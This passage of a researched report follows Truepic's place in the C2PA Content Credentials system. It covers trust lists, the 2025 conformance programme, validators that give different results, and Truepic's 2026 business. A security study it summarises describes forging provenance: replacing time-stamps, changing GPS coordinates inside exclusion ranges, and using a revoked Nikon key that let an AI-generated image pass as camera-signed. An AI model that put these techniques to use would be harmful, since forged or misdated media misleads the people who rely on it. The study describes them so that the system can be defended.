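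Truepic was one of Krawetz's main examples. He created his own root certificate in minutes and used it to issue certificates in the names of Adobe, Microsoft and Nikon. He wrote that Truepic had used "the same approach" to issue certificates for the BBC and OpenAI. He assumed that Truepic had its customers' permission, but pointed out that the technology did not require it. The difference between the two roots in Verify was that the CAI had listed Truepic's.

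This understates the difference. Truepic said it assessed each customer's intended use before issuing a certificate, and it held recognised security certifications, such as ISO 27001. Krawetz's preferred remedy, using the browsers' list, also has a weakness, because that list mainly helps people establish that a website is genuine. A certificate authority can do this well without knowing whether a camera app signs only what its camera captured. The C2PA therefore had a reason to want a separate list, but no equally good reason to run one without published criteria.

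Adobe's investment makes the lack of written criteria harder to defend. Adobe led the organisation that kept the list, and it owned part of a company that advertised the benefits of being on it. Leica and Microsoft also had root certificates on the list, so Truepic's inclusion is not evidence of favouritism. But a rejected applicant had no written standard against which to check Truepic's case, and outsiders could not check whether the reviewers had treated everyone alike.

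The CAI answered that the list was temporary. In its December 2023 announcement, it had described the list as a stopgap until the C2PA could define its requirements, and had promised guidance from the C2PA "early next year". That is a reasonable defence of a short-lived measure, and the C2PA did eventually replace the list with an official one that has written rules for admission. But this took much longer than promised, and the CAI's list stayed open to additions until the end of 2025.

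## 2025 and 2026: new trust rules and validators that disagree

The C2PA published the missing admission rules in 2025. It launched its conformance programme on 4 June, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). The programme assesses products that create Content Credentials, validators that read them, and certificate authorities. Those that pass go on public lists, which can be searched on the Conformance Explorer website.

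An applicant signs a legal agreement, supplies diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. The maker of a signing product must also explain how it generates and stores keys and resists misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the C2PA warned buyers that there was a queue.

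The programme also changed what a certificate names. Truepic's certificates for publishers such as the BBC had named the organisation, but certificates from an approved CA now name an assessed product. The C2PA leaves naming people and organisations to extensions of the standard. One extension, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets a newsroom add its name to a story whose signature identifies only the software. The IPTC reported in April 2026 that this extension now officially accepts the IPTC's list of verified publishers.

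### Verify and Inspect on different lists

Certificates on the interim list when the C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026 keep working until they expire. Validators may still check the list, but the C2PA does not require them to, so two validators that both follow the rules can give different results for an old file.

In early 2026, Verify and Inspect used different trust lists. Verify still used the interim list, and the Content Authenticity Initiative promised only that Verify would move to the official ones "at some point". Inspect, which has passed the conformance programme as a validator, already used the C2PA trust list. Verify could therefore show a named signer for an old Truepic photo while Inspect showed the signer as "Unrecognized".

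Verify has probably adopted the C2PA trust list since then. In its July 2026 guidance, the C2PA directed readers to Verify and defined a "Trusted" result as meaning that the signer is on that list. The guidance does not mention the interim list, so Verify may still use it for older files. The C2PA had earlier said that it expected Verify to distinguish clearly between trust under the two lists.

The two tools also differ in what they display. Inspect can search Adobe's cloud storage for content similar to the pictures used to make a file. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, it can also show links to a creator's social media accounts, but only if the creator edited and signed the file with Adobe's tools. A photo straight from Truepic's camera software would not have those links.

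The table shows how the published rules apply to three Truepic files, assuming the files are unaltered and Truepic's old root certificate is not also on the official list.

| Truepic file | Validator using the interim list | Validator using the C2PA trust list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed under an interim-list certificate while it was valid | Known signer; once the certificate expires, the file also needs a trusted time-stamp | Signer not on the list; Inspect displays "Unrecognized" |
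| Signed after that certificate expired | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Signed under a certificate from an approved CA | Unknown signer, unless the CA is on the interim list too | Trusted; Inspect displays the signer's name and the time |

The need for a trusted time-stamp can cause problems, as it probably did in Ota's test of Truepic's sample video. The C2PA now keeps a separate list of approved time-stamping authorities, so validators have a common basis for deciding which time-stamps to accept.

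### Truepic as a customer of SSL.com

On 18 February 2026 SSL.com, a certificate authority in Houston, announced that it had begun issuing certificates under the new rules for use in commercial products. *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026) listed Truepic, Digitality Consulting and the video company Vbrick as customers.

This is a weaker position than selling certificates from its own authority, because Truepic now relies on another company for at least some certificates and competitors can buy the same ones. SSL.com did not name the Truepic product involved. Only assessed products can receive these certificates, so the announcement suggests at least one had passed assessment or was close to passing.

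Truepic's own authority could also be on the official list, since a company can run an approved authority and still buy from a competitor. But none of the 2026 announcements in Truepic's *Newsroom* is about its authority or products joining the official lists, so their status there remains unconfirmed.

### A security study of the whole system

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues in April 2026, is a security analysis of the C2PA's system. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is from the US National Security Agency. Krawetz, the FotoForensics developer, had criticised Verify's list in 2024 and was hardly neutral, but other people can repeat many of the tests with public validators.

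The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also built a mathematical model of how software signs and checks a file. Researchers can use a computer to check such a model for ways an attacker might interfere, including ones nobody has tried.

In the model, the signer and the validator reliably agree on the assertions in a claim, so an attacker cannot change them undetected. But they do not reliably agree on the time-stamp. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp, so an attacker can replace it with a new one for the same signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and Verify displayed the altered date without a warning.

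An honest time-stamping service certifies only the current time, so this attack can make a picture look newer than it is, but not older. That could still do harm, for example by making a genuine photograph of an event seem to have been taken a week later. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting evidence of the time inside the signed assertions, where an attacker could not replace it.

They also showed that a file can change without failing its hash check. The specification lets a signer leave part of a file outside the hash, in an "exclusion range", so that someone can later remove private details such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data in this range. The team changed the coordinates in a photo from the phone, and ProofMode's validator, which had passed the conformance programme, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

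The team's verdict became harsher between February and April. UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the notice for a February talk by Golaszewski and Krawetz, said the C2PA had achieved its "limited goal" of making changes to assertions detectable. The April study concluded that the system met none of its security goals. That conclusion depends largely on how validators handle revoked certificates. If a validator accepts a signature from a key known to be stolen, a forger with that key can write any assertions they like, and every other check will pass.

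### The revoked Nikon certificate

Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. In November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, withdrawing it before its expiry date. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image with two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Inspect reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, so Verifieddit may have rejected the image for some other reason.

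Golaszewski and colleagues do not report whether Inspect also recognised Nikon as a trusted signer, so a user might still have seen "Unrecognized". But users could not find out from either tool whether Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The C2PA specification makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the validator to query an online service about a particular certificate. This tells the service's operator which certificate someone is checking, and so perhaps whose photo they are looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer a method the C2PA forbids, in which the validator downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches it privately. They have the better argument on privacy, although a downloaded list can be out of date.

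A validator that checked for revocation would also need a rule for signatures made before the revocation. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that a time-stamp lets a validator accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since been revoked. This is sensible when a thief steals a key on a known date, because photos signed before the theft are still good. It works badly for a flaw like the Nikon one, which existed before the certificate was revoked, because a forgery time-stamped during that period could still pass.

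### The Arizona photograph

On 13 January 2025, Arizona Secretary of State Adrian Fontes announced a trial of Content Credentials on his office's official pictures. He compared the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos". His office had photographed the opening day of the state legislature with Microsoft's Content Integrity Tools, according to Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025). Truepic supported those tools and supplied the technology to display the pictures publicly.

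One image from the trial passed validation in January 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the unchanged file failed in both Verify and Inspect a year later. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

Truepic's connection to this failure is uncertain. Its camera software is part of Microsoft's Content Integrity suite, as Truepic had announced earlier, so it may well have captured the picture. But Microsoft had its own root certificate on the interim list and could have supplied the signing certificate. Neither the Arizona announcement nor Golaszewski and colleagues name the signer. The failure shows that a file from a project that used Truepic's technology stopped validating within a year, but not that a Truepic certificate caused the problem.

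The result appears to contradict the CAI and the C2PA, which both say that a file signed while its interim-list certificate was valid "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". That assurance holds only if the file has a trusted time-stamp. A date written by the camera is not enough, because someone who obtained an old key could set a device's clock back and sign a new picture.

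The Arizona file may have lacked a time-stamp, or the validators may not have trusted the one it had. The change of lists could also have contributed in Inspect, which does not use the interim list. That explanation fits Verify less well, because Verify still used the interim list in early 2026 and freezing the list did not remove any certificates.

A photo that cannot be checked after a year is a serious problem for a public office. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain records for 25 months. A photo that fails the check may still be genuine, but an ordinary user can't easily tell whether the certificate has expired or the file was forged.

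### How the C2PA has responded

Before the study was published, Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. The C2PA said that version 2.3 updated how validators check data and detect tampering. Version 2.4 followed in April, but according to Golaszewski and colleagues, it addressed none of the remaining concerns.

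The C2PA's July guidance does not mention the study and describes the conformance programme as an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and securely. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and that nobody examines the source code or how the product works. The C2PA publishes detailed security requirements for products that sign files, so they go too far when they say in their abstract that the programme has no defined requirements. Their narrower criticism, that it sets no security requirements for validators, is more convincing and helps explain how Inspect and Verifieddit could both pass and then disagree.

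Microsoft, a founder of the C2PA, had already raised some of the same issues in January. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) wrote that organisations must update their lists of trusted signers after security incidents, and that certificates should reflect a device's real level of security. They also recommended that public validators consider displaying only results in which users can have high confidence. They were more positive about the conformance programme, which they said now "defines and enforces" security levels.

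The CAI was even more optimistic in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, which presented the programme as part of a shift from Content Credentials being "supported" to being "relied upon". Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Nikon and Arizona cases support that caution, since one tool accepted a signature it should have flagged and two tools rejected an unaltered file.

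In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a fault in how the CAI's own open-source libraries checked certificates. It affected versions of the Rust library before 0.90.6; Truepic's Lens runs on separate code. To exploit the fault, an attacker had to get the victim to open a malicious or compromised web page, and the notice rated it as medium severity.

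### Truepic's business in 2026

Truepic's newsroom lists seven announcements between February and October 2026. Six are about customers or partners, and the seventh is a business award from the magazine *Inc.*

| Date | Partner or customer | Use of Truepic's technology |
|---|---|---|
| February | Aqua Finance | Checking that a project is complete |
| May | Verisk | Inspections ordered from within its Xactware insurance claims software |
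| June | Cotality | Virtual inspections for home and construction loans |
| August | OtterBox | Authenticating images for warranty claims |
| September | ISB Global Services | Photos and videos for Canadian insurers |
| September | Verisk | Image and video checks within its ClaimSearch service |

The OtterBox project is the only one of these with published figures on volume. Truepic reported authenticating images for more than 100,000 warranty claims in the project's first four months, each in under a minute. It did not say how many of the claims it flagged as suspicious turned out to be fraudulent.

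These customers need Verify or Inspect less than a newspaper's readers do. An insurer can request a photo and receive the result through Truepic's service, without checking the signer on a public website. If a claim goes to court years later, the insurer may still need outside proof, which would require a file whose signature remains valid after its certificate expires.

None of the seven announcements involves the CAI. Truepic still works with Adobe through the C2PA, but it has not announced any new joint projects with the CAI in 2026.
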